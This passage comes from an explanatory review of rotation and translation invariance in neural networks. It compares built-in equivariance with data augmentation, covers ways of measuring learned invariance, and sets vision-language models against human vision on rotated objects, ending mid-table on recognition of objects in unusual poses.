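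Another test measured how well the CNN had learned the symmetry by giving it noisy molecules to clean up and checking whether rotating the input rotated the output. The discrepancy was smaller than the CNN's ordinary error, even after training on only 1% of the 1.1 million molecules. A CNN trained without rotated copies also met this standard, while an untrained one did not, so learning to remove noise had by itself taught the network some consistency under rotation. This consistency did not fully carry over to generation. Without augmentation, the share of stable molecules fell from 66% to 61% when the starting molecule was rotated.

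The augmented CNN's outputs for a molecule and its rotated copies matched, but its internal representations of them differed considerably. Nowara and colleagues suggest that the network learns separate representations for different orientations, which could explain why it needs so many weights. Moskalev and colleagues similarly found that MLPs had learned separate features for each orientation of a digit.

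### Recognising scanned objects

The broadest comparison for recognition is *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* by Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027). It covers ten point-cloud classifiers: five ordinary networks, three with built-in rotation invariance and two with vector features. The objects come from five datasets, two of computer-made 3D models and three of real scans.

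The first experiment measured how much a network's internal description of an object changed between a mild and a severe disturbance. A value of 0 means no change. The table gives results for one of the collections of computer-made models, with rotation about the vertical axis.

| Network | Built-in rotation invariance | Change under rotation | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | No | 0.259 | 0.143 |
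| DGCNN | No | 0.169 | 0.105 |
| PointMLP | No | 0.024 | 0.264 |
| RIConv | Yes | below 0.001 | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | Yes | below 0.001 | 0.537 |
| RISurConv | Yes | 0.002 | 0.529 |

The built-in invariance worked as intended, but these networks were among the most sensitive to noise in four of the five collections. They represent each point relative to axes computed from its neighbours, so noise that moves the neighbours also tilts the axes. Turning each object to a standard pose before classifying it also hurt performance under noise.

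Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained all ten networks with rotated, noisy or partly hidden copies of the objects, penalizing each network for representing a copy differently from its original. They tested the networks on a separate benchmark, designed by other researchers, with 15 kinds of corruption. The best ordinary network, PointMLP, and the best invariant one, RIConv++, both averaged 82.3% accuracy. In two repeats with different random starts, PointNet++ was the best ordinary network and stayed within 2.5 points of RIConv++. RIConv++ had averaged only 77.5% before this training, so at least part of its earlier weakness came from how it had been trained, not from invariance itself.

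The training helped mainly with disturbances like those it included. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 points on partly hidden objects and 13.4 points on simulated laser scans, which also lack parts of the surface. These were among the hardest tests beforehand, with accuracies of 43% and 36%. Stray background points were harder still, at 30%, but the training had included nothing similar, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The training did include rotation and ordinary noise, but the networks already handled these well, and accuracy hardly changed. The 5.8-point gain on impulse noise fits this pattern less well, because the study does not count impulse noise among the trained disturbances.

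Networks trained on the altered copies alone, without the penalty, made the same gains on hidden surfaces, but their accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on rotated, sheared and distorted objects. With the penalty, these losses stayed within 1.3 points. The altered copies therefore produced the gains, and the penalty mainly protected the networks' other abilities.

The networks with built-in invariance kept one advantage in a final test, for which Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the five ordinary networks with a much wider range of rotations, then rotated 300 objects in steps of 10° about four kinds of axis. RIConv++'s accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 94.7% at every angle. PointMLP was on average 3.7 points lower, and 6.7 at worst, while PointNet++ averaged 10.4 points lower. The gaps were about as large for unrotated objects as for rotated ones. The ordinary networks had therefore learned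 to treat all angles nearly alike, but had lost some accuracy at every angle. After training with the wider rotations, DGCNN's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7% on undisturbed objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% under strong noise.

Learned invariance thus had a drawback too, and exact symmetry did not guarantee higher accuracy. Each of the two networks with vector features had exactly the same accuracy at every angle, 87.3% for one and 84.3% for the other, but PointMLP's average accuracy was higher than both.

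### Equivariant vision transformers

Building rotation symmetry into a vision transformer requires changing almost every part. In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply rotated or mirrored copies of the filters that read each patch, and tie together the weights that process the resulting features. They also change the position codes. Successive quarter turns move the top left patch to the top right, bottom right and bottom left, so these four positions share one code. The network then cannot use the codes to tell the top of a picture from the bottom.

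Their results on ImageNet varied with the size and type of network.

| Network | Ordinary version | Equivariant version | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny vision transformer | 74.3% | 74.4% | Rotation |
| Tiny vision transformer | 74.3% | 74.6% | Reflection |
| Small vision transformer | 78.2% | 78.7% | Reflection |
| Base vision transformer | 77.2% | 80.3% | Reflection |
| Swin, tiny | 81.0% | 82.1% | Rotation |
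| Swin, tiny | 81.0% | 81.1% | Reflection |

The last column follows the paper's labels. Swin is a transformer in which patches exchange information within small windows. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came with reflection, which suits photographs because most objects look equally natural in a mirror. But the ordinary base model is a poor reference point. It did worse than the small model, which has a quarter as many weights, and that is a sign of overfitting. The equivariant version has 38 million weights instead of 87 million, and the reduction alone might have helped. The training methods of Touvron and colleagues had already brought an ordinary base-size transformer to 81.8%, higher than the equivariant version's 80.3%.

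Aerial photographs are a better test of rotation, since they have no natural upright direction. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, trained very small transformers, with at most half a million weights, on a collection of 30,400 aerial images in 38 classes. Some had the eight symmetries of a square built in, while others used hexagonal patches and had up to twelve symmetries. With 10% of the training images, the networks with built-in symmetry did clearly better than the ordinary ones, but with all the training images there was practically no difference. With the smaller training set, a network with six of the hexagon's symmetries did slightly better than one with all twelve, so more symmetry did not always help.

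Tissue samples under a microscope have no natural orientation either. In *Equi-ViT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) changed only the part of a vision transformer that takes in the image patches. The new filters are soft concentric rings, which look the same at every rotation. The team trained several networks on 100,000 images of nine kinds of tissue and tested them on images rotated in 10° steps.

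| Network | Original orientation | Average over all angles | Standard deviation across angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 88.2% | 83.1% | 6.9 |
| Transformer with ring filters | 87.0% | 86.8% | 0.6 |
| Ordinary CNN | 93.7% | 87.3% | 5.1 |
| CNN with ring filters | 95.6% | 95.2% | 0.2 |

The ring filters made both kinds of network far steadier. But Chen and colleagues deliberately trained every network without rotated images, so the study does not show whether augmentation would have worked as well. With ring filters, the CNN was also more accurate than the transformer, although it had less than a twentieth as many weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the transformer's greater need for training data.

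They also tried a transformer whose patch filters are equivariant to a fixed set of rotations, such as quarter turns. It averaged 74.5% across all angles, less than the ordinary transformer. They suggest that it performed poorly at angles between those rotations.

Built-in rotational symmetry can also help a model that has already been trained on a lot of data. *EquiVLA* (2026) adds it to GR00T N1.5, a pretrained model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 92.6% on a set of simulated tasks, and from 54% to 72% on five tasks with a real robot. The comparison is with the original model, not a version trained on rotated scenes, so it doesn't show whether augmentation would have worked as well.

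### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because a symmetry fits some tasks better than others. An isolated molecule has exactly the same energy in every orientation, while most photographs have a right way up. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested a deliberately wrong symmetry on a toy problem, in which networks had to decide whether a point lies on a petal of a flower-shaped pattern that looks the same after one nth of a full turn. Networks with 1,185 weights did worse with the wrong rotations built in than with none, so the benefit depended on the rotations matching the task.

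In the same toy study, Adly's augmented network averaged its outputs over all rotated copies during training, before computing the error. The study found that this network could match the equivariant network exactly if it also averaged them during testing. Averaging at both stages makes the two networks' computations the same, so the identical results follow from the design. They offer little evidence about ordinary augmentation, which does not average outputs across copies.

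The amount of data also matters, but its effect depends on the method. In the experiments with solid objects and aerial images, built-in symmetry helped most when data was scarce. But for some networks that give each point its own axes, Lippmann and Hamprecht report that augmentation sometimes gave better accuracy with little data, while built-in symmetry brought faster improvement as the data grew. A study that tests only one size of data set can therefore favour either approach.

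The outcome can also depend on how the comparison defines an equal budget. An equivariant network reuses each weight many times. In the experiment with solid objects, the equivariant transformer performed about 61 operations per weight for each piece of input during training, compared with 6 for the ordinary one. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ tenfold in computation, which matters for studies such as Ông and Bökman's that match the number of weights. Matching the number of operations is also imperfect, because current chips handle the large, uniform calculations of ordinary networks more efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same number of operations could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time. A slowdown of that size would cancel most of the thirteenfold reduction in computation implied by their curves. Ngo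 and Ravanbakhsh's comparison is more convincing here because the equivariant advantage remained when they measured hours of training.

Equivariant networks can also be harder to train, because researchers have less experience with suitable starting weights and settings. In the point-cloud study, RISurConv's accuracy on undisturbed objects fell from 89.2% to 75.3% when Chowdhury and colleagues introduced the altered copies and the penalty from the start. Increasing the penalty gradually over the first ten passes fixed the problem, so the first result alone would have underestimated the architecture. Ordinary networks can be hard to train too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left standard transformers out of their comparison because training became unstable at larger sizes.

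## How invariant trained vision models are

Studies that compare built-in symmetry with augmentation usually train new networks, but most people use vision models that a company or laboratory has already trained, typically on photographs and without built-in rotation symmetry. Researchers can measure how invariant these models have become by transforming an image and recording how the network's output, or the activations in one of its layers, change.

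### Measuring the response to a tiny change

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast a network's output starts to change when a transformation sets in, after removing the change that an equivariant network should show. Write g_t for a shift by t pixels (or a turn by t degrees) and g′_t for the corresponding change in the output. The Lie derivative of the network f at the image x is

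d/dt [ (g′_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0.

Suppose a network should output the position of a bright dot, but always outputs 0.9 times the true value. For a dot at position 10, it outputs 9. After the dot shifts by 0.1 pixels, it outputs 9.09, and subtracting the expected shift of 0.1 leaves 8.99. The result has changed by −0.01 over 0.1 pixels, so the Lie derivative is −0.1 per pixel. For a correct network, it would be 0. For a classifier, the expected change is zero, so the Lie derivative is the rate at which the class scores change as the image shifts. Gruver and colleagues square the Lie derivative and average over outputs and images to get a single number, the local equivariance error.

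The measure also shows which layers the error comes from. By the chain rule, a network's Lie derivative is a sum of one term per layer, and later layers can enlarge or shrink the terms from earlier ones. In CNNs, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear steps, both of which cause aliasing. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from cutting the image into patches.

The Lie derivative does not measure invariance to large transformations. A classifier's output could stay constant while a chair is rotated within a degree of upright, and the classifier could still fail when the chair is upside down. If the derivative were zero for every possible image, the small steps would add up to full invariance, but a low average over ordinary photographs does not establish that. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with two other measures that used shifts of up to ten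 pixels, though that is still a small distance in a photograph a few hundred pixels wide.

### What 410 classifiers have in common

"The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" measured equivariance error in 410 pretrained image classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers and networks built mainly from MLPs. More accurate models tended to have smaller equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Vision transformers were often more equivariant than CNNs, but the difference was not significant between models of equal accuracy. The correlation doesn't show whether equivariance makes models more accurate or better training improves both.

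Comparisons within families of models give some idea of what reduces the error. Zhang's blurring step reduced it in ResNet-50, but Gruver and colleagues found that larger models, more training data and modern training methods had a much greater effect. When they held the architecture and size fixed, the difference was smaller. A better training recipe or far more data reduced the error in ResNeXt-50, which is almost identical to ResNet-50, about as much as blurring did in ResNet-50. The better recipe relied on Mixup and CutMix, neither of which imitates moving objects.

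The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and least equivariant on images unlike either, such as microscope slides of tissue and photographs of the retina. This fits the nativist expectation that learned invariance weakens on unfamiliar images. But equivariance fell about as much in CNNs as in transformers, so convolution gave no visible protection.

Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and it reached an error rate of 1.14%. Six networks with built-in rotation symmetry had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%, and the transformer was more accurate than four of them. The training digits covered all angles, so this result shows that a general network can learn the symmetry from ample examples, but not how it would perform at angles missing from its training data.

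### Invariance that follows the data

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, asked where a model's invariance comes from. They took a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each in an untrained version and in versions trained on ImageNet, and measured the distance d between a network's internal descriptions of an image and of its transformed copy. They compared it with the distance b between the descriptions of two unrelated images:

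invariance = (b − d) / b.

A score of 1 means the description did not change, and 0 means it changed as much as it would if the picture were replaced with another.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes of colour and brightness. It left average invariance to enlargement unchanged and lowered invariance to rotation and shear. Augmenting the data with random crops raised invariance to shifts a little further and had no clear effect on invariance to most other transformations. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the CNN, even before training. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the variation in the data matters more than either the architecture or the augmentation.

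This does not contradict the trend for rotation among the 410 classifiers. Gruver and colleagues compared trained models with one another and measured only their response to infinitesimal rotations. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and used much larger rotations.

To find out how real photographs vary, they looked for transformations that make one picture of a class more similar to another of that class. No transformation did this for every class. Rotation worked best for velvet, wool and other textiles, which have no right way up. Across all classes, 78% of the best transformations changed an image's appearance and only 22% changed its geometry. Transformations were much more likely to rank among a class's top five if training had made the networks more invariant to them. The fall in invariance to rotation fits this pattern, because most objects in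 photographs are upright and their orientation helps identify them.

Photographs also tend to show objects from a narrow range of directions. In *Every9D-22M*, Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026) mapped the camera directions in ImageNet3D and Pascal3D+, two standard collections with known poses, and found them clustered at the usual angles, level with the object. If invariance depends on the variation in the training data, a network trained on such pictures is unlikely to become invariant to views from above or below.

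Of the transformations used to augment the training images, translation helped ResNet-18 most, which is surprising if CNNs have built-in translation invariance. Without augmentation, the network classified 63.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Shifting the training images at random by up to 30% raised this to 69.1%, nearly as much as the standard random crops, which also change an object's size and reached 70.1%. The study covers only two architectures and one data set, but its main conclusion agrees with the broader survey by Gruver and colleagues.

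### Separating invariance from equivariance inside a network

If a layer's response changes when the image moves, the layer may have lost track of the object, or it may have recorded the object in a new place. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, designed two scores to distinguish these cases. They feed a layer a set of images and then transformed copies of them. A statistical method called canonical correlation analysis then pairs spatial patterns in the first set of responses with patterns in the second, so that the two members of a pair grow strong and weak together. If ρᵢ is the correlation within pair i, and cᵢ measures how far its two patterns coincide, then

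equivariance score = average of ρᵢ,
invariance score = average of ρᵢcᵢ.

If shifting the input moves every response two places to the right, each new pattern is an exact, displaced copy of the original, so the equivariance score is high and the invariance score is low. If the information is lost, both scores are low.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the data. Augmenting the training data with slightly rotated, shifted and resized images raised both scores. In the deepest layer, equivariance rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. The test transformations were also small, with rotations of at most 15°.

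An ImageNet-trained vision transformer behaved differently from the CNNs. Its equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers and fell back to 0.47, and its invariance never exceeded about 0.06. These results may be compatible with the finding that transformers are at least as steady as CNNs, because Lin and colleagues scored only the patches, not the class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. The patches can still encode where things are while the model's final answer stays the same.

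Every measure of this kind carries an assumption about how a layer ought to respond, and the assumption can be wrong. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives the same responses after a half-turn, in their new places but with the opposite sign. Nothing is lost, yet a measure that expects the responses only to change places reports a large error. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found that a version of the Lie derivative measure could rank networks backwards for this reason. They tested it on small networks for point clouds:

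| Network | Lie derivative error | Error by pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| MLP trained with rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| MLP trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained MLP | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The features of the exactly equivariant network turn with the object, but a high score required them to stay fixed. The untrained network scored best because its output hardly depended on its input. The last column uses a measure without this requirement. It tabulates how similar a layer's features are for each pair of images, then compares that table with the one for the rotated images.

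Schlesinger and colleagues also showed that SEIS can register a change in which channels carry the information as a loss of that information. Their own measure has the opposite weakness and barely detects the damage done by poor downsampling. The ranking of the 410 classifiers is fairly safe from their main objection, since few would dispute that a class label should stay the same when a picture moves slightly. Claims about hidden layers depend more on the choice of measure.

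### Rotated photographs, sketches and letters

A vision-language model joins a vision network to a language model and answers questions about images. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (April 2026), Qiu, Meurer and colleagues published SERGE, a test of such models. They showed each model two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. In half the pairs it could, and in the other half the second image was a rotated version of something else. The table gives recall, the share of true rotations to which a model answered "yes", for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Both models have since been superseded.

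| Images | Angles | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Photographs | 10° to 90° | 97.9% | 89.4% |
| Sketches of objects | 10° to 90° | 91.6% | 80.7% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 53.4% | 78.6% |
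| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39.1% | 37.0% |

Qiu and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5.2's recall fell from 99% on photographs to 85% on sketches and 70% on characters. The characters were rotated by smaller angles than the pictures, so the fairer comparison is 98% on photographs, 92% on sketches and 70% on characters. Nine people made no mistakes on a short version of the character test.

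Qiu and colleagues infer from this decline that the models depend on familiar, meaningful content. A model that recognises the same dog in both photographs can answer "yes" without comparing any shapes, but it can match letters in an unknown script only by their shape. A second task, matching characters of different sizes, strongly supports this inference. GPT-5.2 recognised over 98% of true matches among English letters, printed or handwritten, but 66% among characters from the 50 scripts.

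The rotation results for letters fit the familiarity explanation less well. If familiarity explained the performance, English letters should have been the easiest characters, yet GPT-5.2 recognised fewer of them than of characters from the 50 scripts. This is partly because it answered "yes" more readily to the unfamiliar characters, for which it also wrongly accepted 19% of the false pairs, compared with 3% to 5% for English. But counting both kinds of error, its accuracy still showed no benefit from familiarity, at 76% on the 50 scripts, 74% on printed English and 68% on handwritten English. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on printed English but worst on handwritten English. Familiarity is also not the only difference between photographs and letters, since colour, texture and background all help to match one photograph with another.

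### Wording, examples and the bias towards "no"

Most of the models answered "no" far too often. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B rejected nearly all the false pairs of characters but also most of the true ones. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked it to choose between two statements, one saying that the images showed the same character rotated and the other that they showed different characters. For printed English letters, recall rose from 6% to 81% with no false "yes" answers, so most of the original failure came from the form of the question. For the 50 scripts, recall rose from 13% to 89%, but the share of false pairs that the model correctly rejected fell from 95% to 39%, so the new question had mainly replaced a bias towards "no" with a bias towards "yes".

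Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed by less than four points across the different wordings, so wording does not explain its errors. Qiu and colleagues did not vary the wording for GPT-5.2, but they did give it two worked examples, one of a rotated pair and one of a false pair. For Malayalam characters, its recall rose from 34% to 85%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. For Braille, recall rose from 8% to 73% and correct rejections fell from 100% to 92%. Two examples can hardly teach a model geometry, so GPT-5.2 must have been able to compare the shapes better than its first answers suggested. The same examples did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on Malayalam and worsened them on Braille. The test includes only a few dozen characters from each script, so the figures are rough.

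Answering the question also takes more than invariance. To say how two pictures relate, a model has to keep the information about orientation that a perfectly invariant description discards. The models could nearly always name the object in the photographs and their rotated copies. Even for sketches, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 96.5%. These models were therefore largely invariant to rotation when they only had to name familiar objects, but Qwen3-VL-8B performed at chance when judging rotations of the sketches.

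### Information that the answers leave unused

Vision networks keep much of the information about how a character has been rotated. Qiu and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read the angle of rotation from four vision networks' representations of a character and its rotated copy. With nine angles to choose from, guessing would give 11% accuracy, and the classifiers reached 78% to 93%. The best result came from DINOv2, which was also the least invariant of the four, meaning its representations changed most as the characters turned. Classifiers using the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 83%, although the complete model was at chance on the rotation question. However, the classifiers saw only true rotations, so their task was easier than deciding whether two characters were the same.

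*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, by Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), comes closer to that harder task. It adapts a classic experiment by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who showed people two unfamiliar figures made of cubes and asked whether the second was a rotated copy of the first or its mirror image. Mason and colleagues generated 20,000 such pairs for each of several conditions, using block figures, strings of letters and tables of fruit. They then trained a small classifier on large vision transformers' representations of the pairs, without changing the transformers.

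In most conditions, the classifier could tell rotated objects from mirrored ones, usually best with descriptions from the middle layers. It did worse with larger rotations, much as people take longer to judge them. When the block figures could turn freely in depth, only the largest version of DINOv3 held enough information to tell the two apart, and only in one or two layers. A transformer trained on class labels did worse than those trained without them, perhaps because training on labels rewards a network for ignoring pose. In the successful layers, the descriptions of a slowly turning figure traced a smooth loop, so these layers had become approximately equivariant rather than invariant.

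The title slightly overstates the result. The transformers supplied the information, but the small classifier learned how to use it from thousands of labelled pairs. The result also depends on the training method. Transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images failed at every layer, yet a transformer pretrained the same way did well on rotated digits after Gruver and colleagues continued training the whole network.

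Part of the trouble in vision-language models seems to arise after the vision network. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe 3,729 sketches, with sentences such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." None of the examples involved rotation. On other sketches, recall for rotations rose from 13% to 82%, and the model still rejected every false pair. They take this as evidence that familiarity matters, and it is their strongest evidence because they changed familiarity directly. The result is equally strong evidence against the idea that the model had no usable information about geometry, because the vision network did not change.

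### Predicting a rotation and judging its size

Newer tests measure whether models can predict the result of a rotation, as well as whether they can recognize rotated inputs. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine open models on short strings that become other legible strings when turned upside down, as 86 becomes 98. Six of the models read more than 93% of the strings correctly in either position. When the models saw only the first position and had to predict the result of a half-turn, none of the nine got more than 6.1% right. Most of the difficulty is probably not visual, because the models also did badly when they received the strings as text.

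In *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026), Wang, Cai and colleagues studied rotation in depth. They used photographs of 73 products on a turntable and asked twelve models about the angle between two views. All twelve models have since been superseded, including the newest, GPT-5.4, which was released in 2026.

| Task | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.4 (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 99.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
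| Small, medium or large turn? | 42.0% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Which view follows a given turn? | 36.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3% on the second and third tasks. The first may require little more than noticing that two pictures differ. On the other tasks, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by only 1 to 11 points.

When asked for an exact angle, three open models chose 0°, 90° or 180° at least 92% of the time, and they kept doing so after the researchers removed the pictures. Their answers apparently came largely from language patterns. Again, a simple classifier could extract more information about the approximate angle from the models' internal states than the models reported. Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder to read this information from the vision network and pass it back to the model as text. The average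 accuracy of three open models across the benchmark's eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points but remained well below human accuracy.

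## Adult human vision compared with networks

People are far better than the vision-language models at comparing rotated objects, but human vision also has limits. It handles changes of size very well, changes of position fairly well and rotation less well. Performance also depends on the stimuli and the task, and for years experiments on shifts in position, the simplest transformation, seemed to contradict one another.

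### New objects in new places

Adults can recognise a chair out of the corner of the eye, but they have already seen chairs all over their visual field. To find out whether people can recognise things at new positions without such practice, researchers have to teach them something unfamiliar at one position on the retina and test them at another. Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020) call this ability online tolerance in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*.

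Early experiments suggested that people have little online tolerance. In 1990, Nazir and O'Regan reported limited transfer for dot patterns that people had learned at one retinal position. In 1998, Dill and Fahle asked people whether two unfamiliar patterns were the same. People found this easier when both patterns appeared in the same place than when the second was just 2° away. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

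In *Does learned shape selectivity in inferior temporal cortex automatically generalize* (2008), Cox and DiCarlo found a similar limit in monkeys. According to Blything and colleagues' review, a monkey that had learned to identify four new objects at one retinal position performed at chance when they appeared 4° away. Cox and DiCarlo also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes. More neurons distinguished the objects at the trained position than at the new one. They concluded that, at least under some conditions, this selectivity doesn't transfer automatically, and that visual experience may help build position tolerance.

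An experiment by Li and DiCarlo also supports a role for experience. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes how they swapped one object for another whenever a monkey moved its eyes towards a particular position. Neurons that had preferred the first object to the second lost some of that preference or even reversed it. Changing which images followed one another therefore changed which images evoked similar responses.

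Blything and colleagues found much more tolerance in people. They taught 70 students to sort 24 unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes into two categories, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The shapes came in pairs that had similar parts in different arrangements. Each member of a pair belonged to a different category, so students could not sort the shapes by their parts alone. The shape disappeared if an eye tracker detected a student looking more than 1.5° from the centre of the screen.

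| Where students learned the shapes | Viewing time at test | Trained position | 9° away | 18° away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Unlimited | 98% | 94% | – |
| Centre | 0.1 seconds | 97% | 82% | – |
| One side | 0.1 seconds | – | 88% | 84% |
| Half the shapes on each side | 0.1 seconds | 97% | – | 89% |

Accuracy stayed far above chance even when the shapes were shifted by 18°, more than three times their width. Poor vision away from the centre does not fully explain the remaining losses, because in a further experiment students scored 93% at a trained position on one side and 85% at an untrained position equally far out on the other. Blything and colleagues therefore describe human vision as extremely tolerant of shifts but not invariant to them. Their figures come from people who learned the shapes well, because the researchers excluded 17 others who failed to complete the training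 within 90 minutes.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in the stimuli explain part of the conflict. Many of the patterns in the earlier experiments looked little like real objects and differed from one another only in fine detail. Blything and colleagues suggest that such patterns may force people to rely on early visual representations, which are tied to particular places on the retina. Experiments have usually found more tolerance when the stimuli resembled real objects or differed in the arrangement of their parts. In 2001, for example, Dill and Edelman found that people tolerated 8° shifts in shapes made of scrambled animal parts.

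Studies of simpler visual skills fit this explanation. Harris and Sagi (2018), in *Visual learning with reduced adaptation is eccentricity-specific*, trained people to discriminate textures. Earlier work had shown that such learning could transfer between positions equally far from the centre of gaze if the training avoided repeatedly stimulating one spot. Harris and Sagi used this kind of training, but the learning still did not transfer between positions at different distances from the centre.

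The task matters too. Dill and Fahle's volunteers compared two patterns shown in quick succession, whereas Blything and colleagues' students had learned each shape thoroughly before the test. One hypothesis is that people store one memory of an object's shape regardless of position and another of the original view, including where the object appeared. Different tasks could draw on different memories. Blything and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically tested the effects of task and stimulus complexity.

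How well people recognise an object in a new position also depends on its size and its distance from the centre of gaze. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* tested people on Korean letters they could not read. The researchers flashed a letter for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, and two seconds later flashed either the same letter or a similar one. When people first saw a letter 2° tall at the centre of gaze, they still recognised it 7° away. With letters 0.5° tall, accuracy dropped significantly after a shift of only 1°.

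Visual sharpness declines away from the centre, but this does not fully explain the volunteers' difficulty. Three native Koreans scored above 85% at the farthest positions used for each letter size, so people who knew the letters could see them there. The other volunteers also did worse when they first saw a letter off-centre and then had to recognise it at the centre than in the reverse order. Blything and colleagues found no such asymmetry, but the two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why.

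### Changes of size

People tolerated changes in size much better. In the same study, researchers showed letters at the centre and made the second letter up to ten times larger or smaller than the first. Accuracy stayed above 83%, and the size change had no statistically significant effect. Many neurons in the monkey brain show similar tolerance. According to *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields*, one study found that about 20% of cells in the front part of IT responded across more than a 16-fold range of sizes, and about 40% across less than a fourfold range.

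The letter experiment also included a CNN trained on handwritten digits of many sizes and at many positions. It recognised digits despite changes in size but did considerably worse than people on Korean letters. A network with built-in scale invariance came closer to the human results. It samples the centre of the image at several resolutions and the periphery only coarsely, and applies the same weights at every resolution. Its tolerance of shifts also increased with letter size and decreased with distance from the centre, as in people.

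The researchers conclude that models of human vision should build in scale invariance, although they allow that people might acquire it early in life. The comparison can't settle whether people learn it, because the CNN had trained only on digits, while the adults had spent decades watching all kinds of things approach and recede. Broader training might have helped the CNN handle changes in scale, as pretraining on ImageNet helps with shifts in position. When Blything and colleagues tested CNNs on their own shapes, a pretrained one lost about as much accuracy after a shift as people did. A CNN that averaged over all positions made no errors, so it matched human performance less closely.

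### The cost of rotation

Rotation often slows people down. In a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur, the time people took to name sketches of everyday objects rose in proportion to how far each sketch was rotated from upright. In Shepard and Metzler's task, people decide whether two block figures match, and the time they take also rises in proportion to the angle between the figures. They seem to turn one figure in their minds until it lines up with the other. Faces are particularly hard to recognise upside down, even for people who recognise the same faces instantly when upright.

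A system with complete rotation invariance would recognize a tilted sketch as quickly as an upright one. Human recognition is closer to invariant for size than for rotation. Biederman and Cooper found that seeing a line drawing once sped up its later recognition by the same amount whether or not its size had changed.

The visual cortex may also benefit from keeping information about pose. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* compared many networks with recordings from monkeys and people. Networks predicted brain responses better if they represented features such as an object's pose separately from its identity, but those with very high invariance to pose predicted them noticeably worse. The trained networks were more invariant to background and lighting than an untrained ResNet-50, but less invariant to pose and viewpoint. Someone reaching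 for a chair needs to know which way it faces, so discarding pose entirely would be a disadvantage.

### People and networks on unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same test. They used 3D models of 51 kinds of object, without backgrounds, and rotated each model in 180 random ways. EfficientNet, a CNN that had done well in an earlier survey of 37 networks, classified the resulting images. The test had 51 upright images and 96 rotated ones, of which EfficientNet had recognised 51 and got 45 wrong. People and the other networks chose between the correct label and an alternative based on EfficientNet's guesses.

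Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask of flickering coloured squares. They then repeated the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per image.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
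| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

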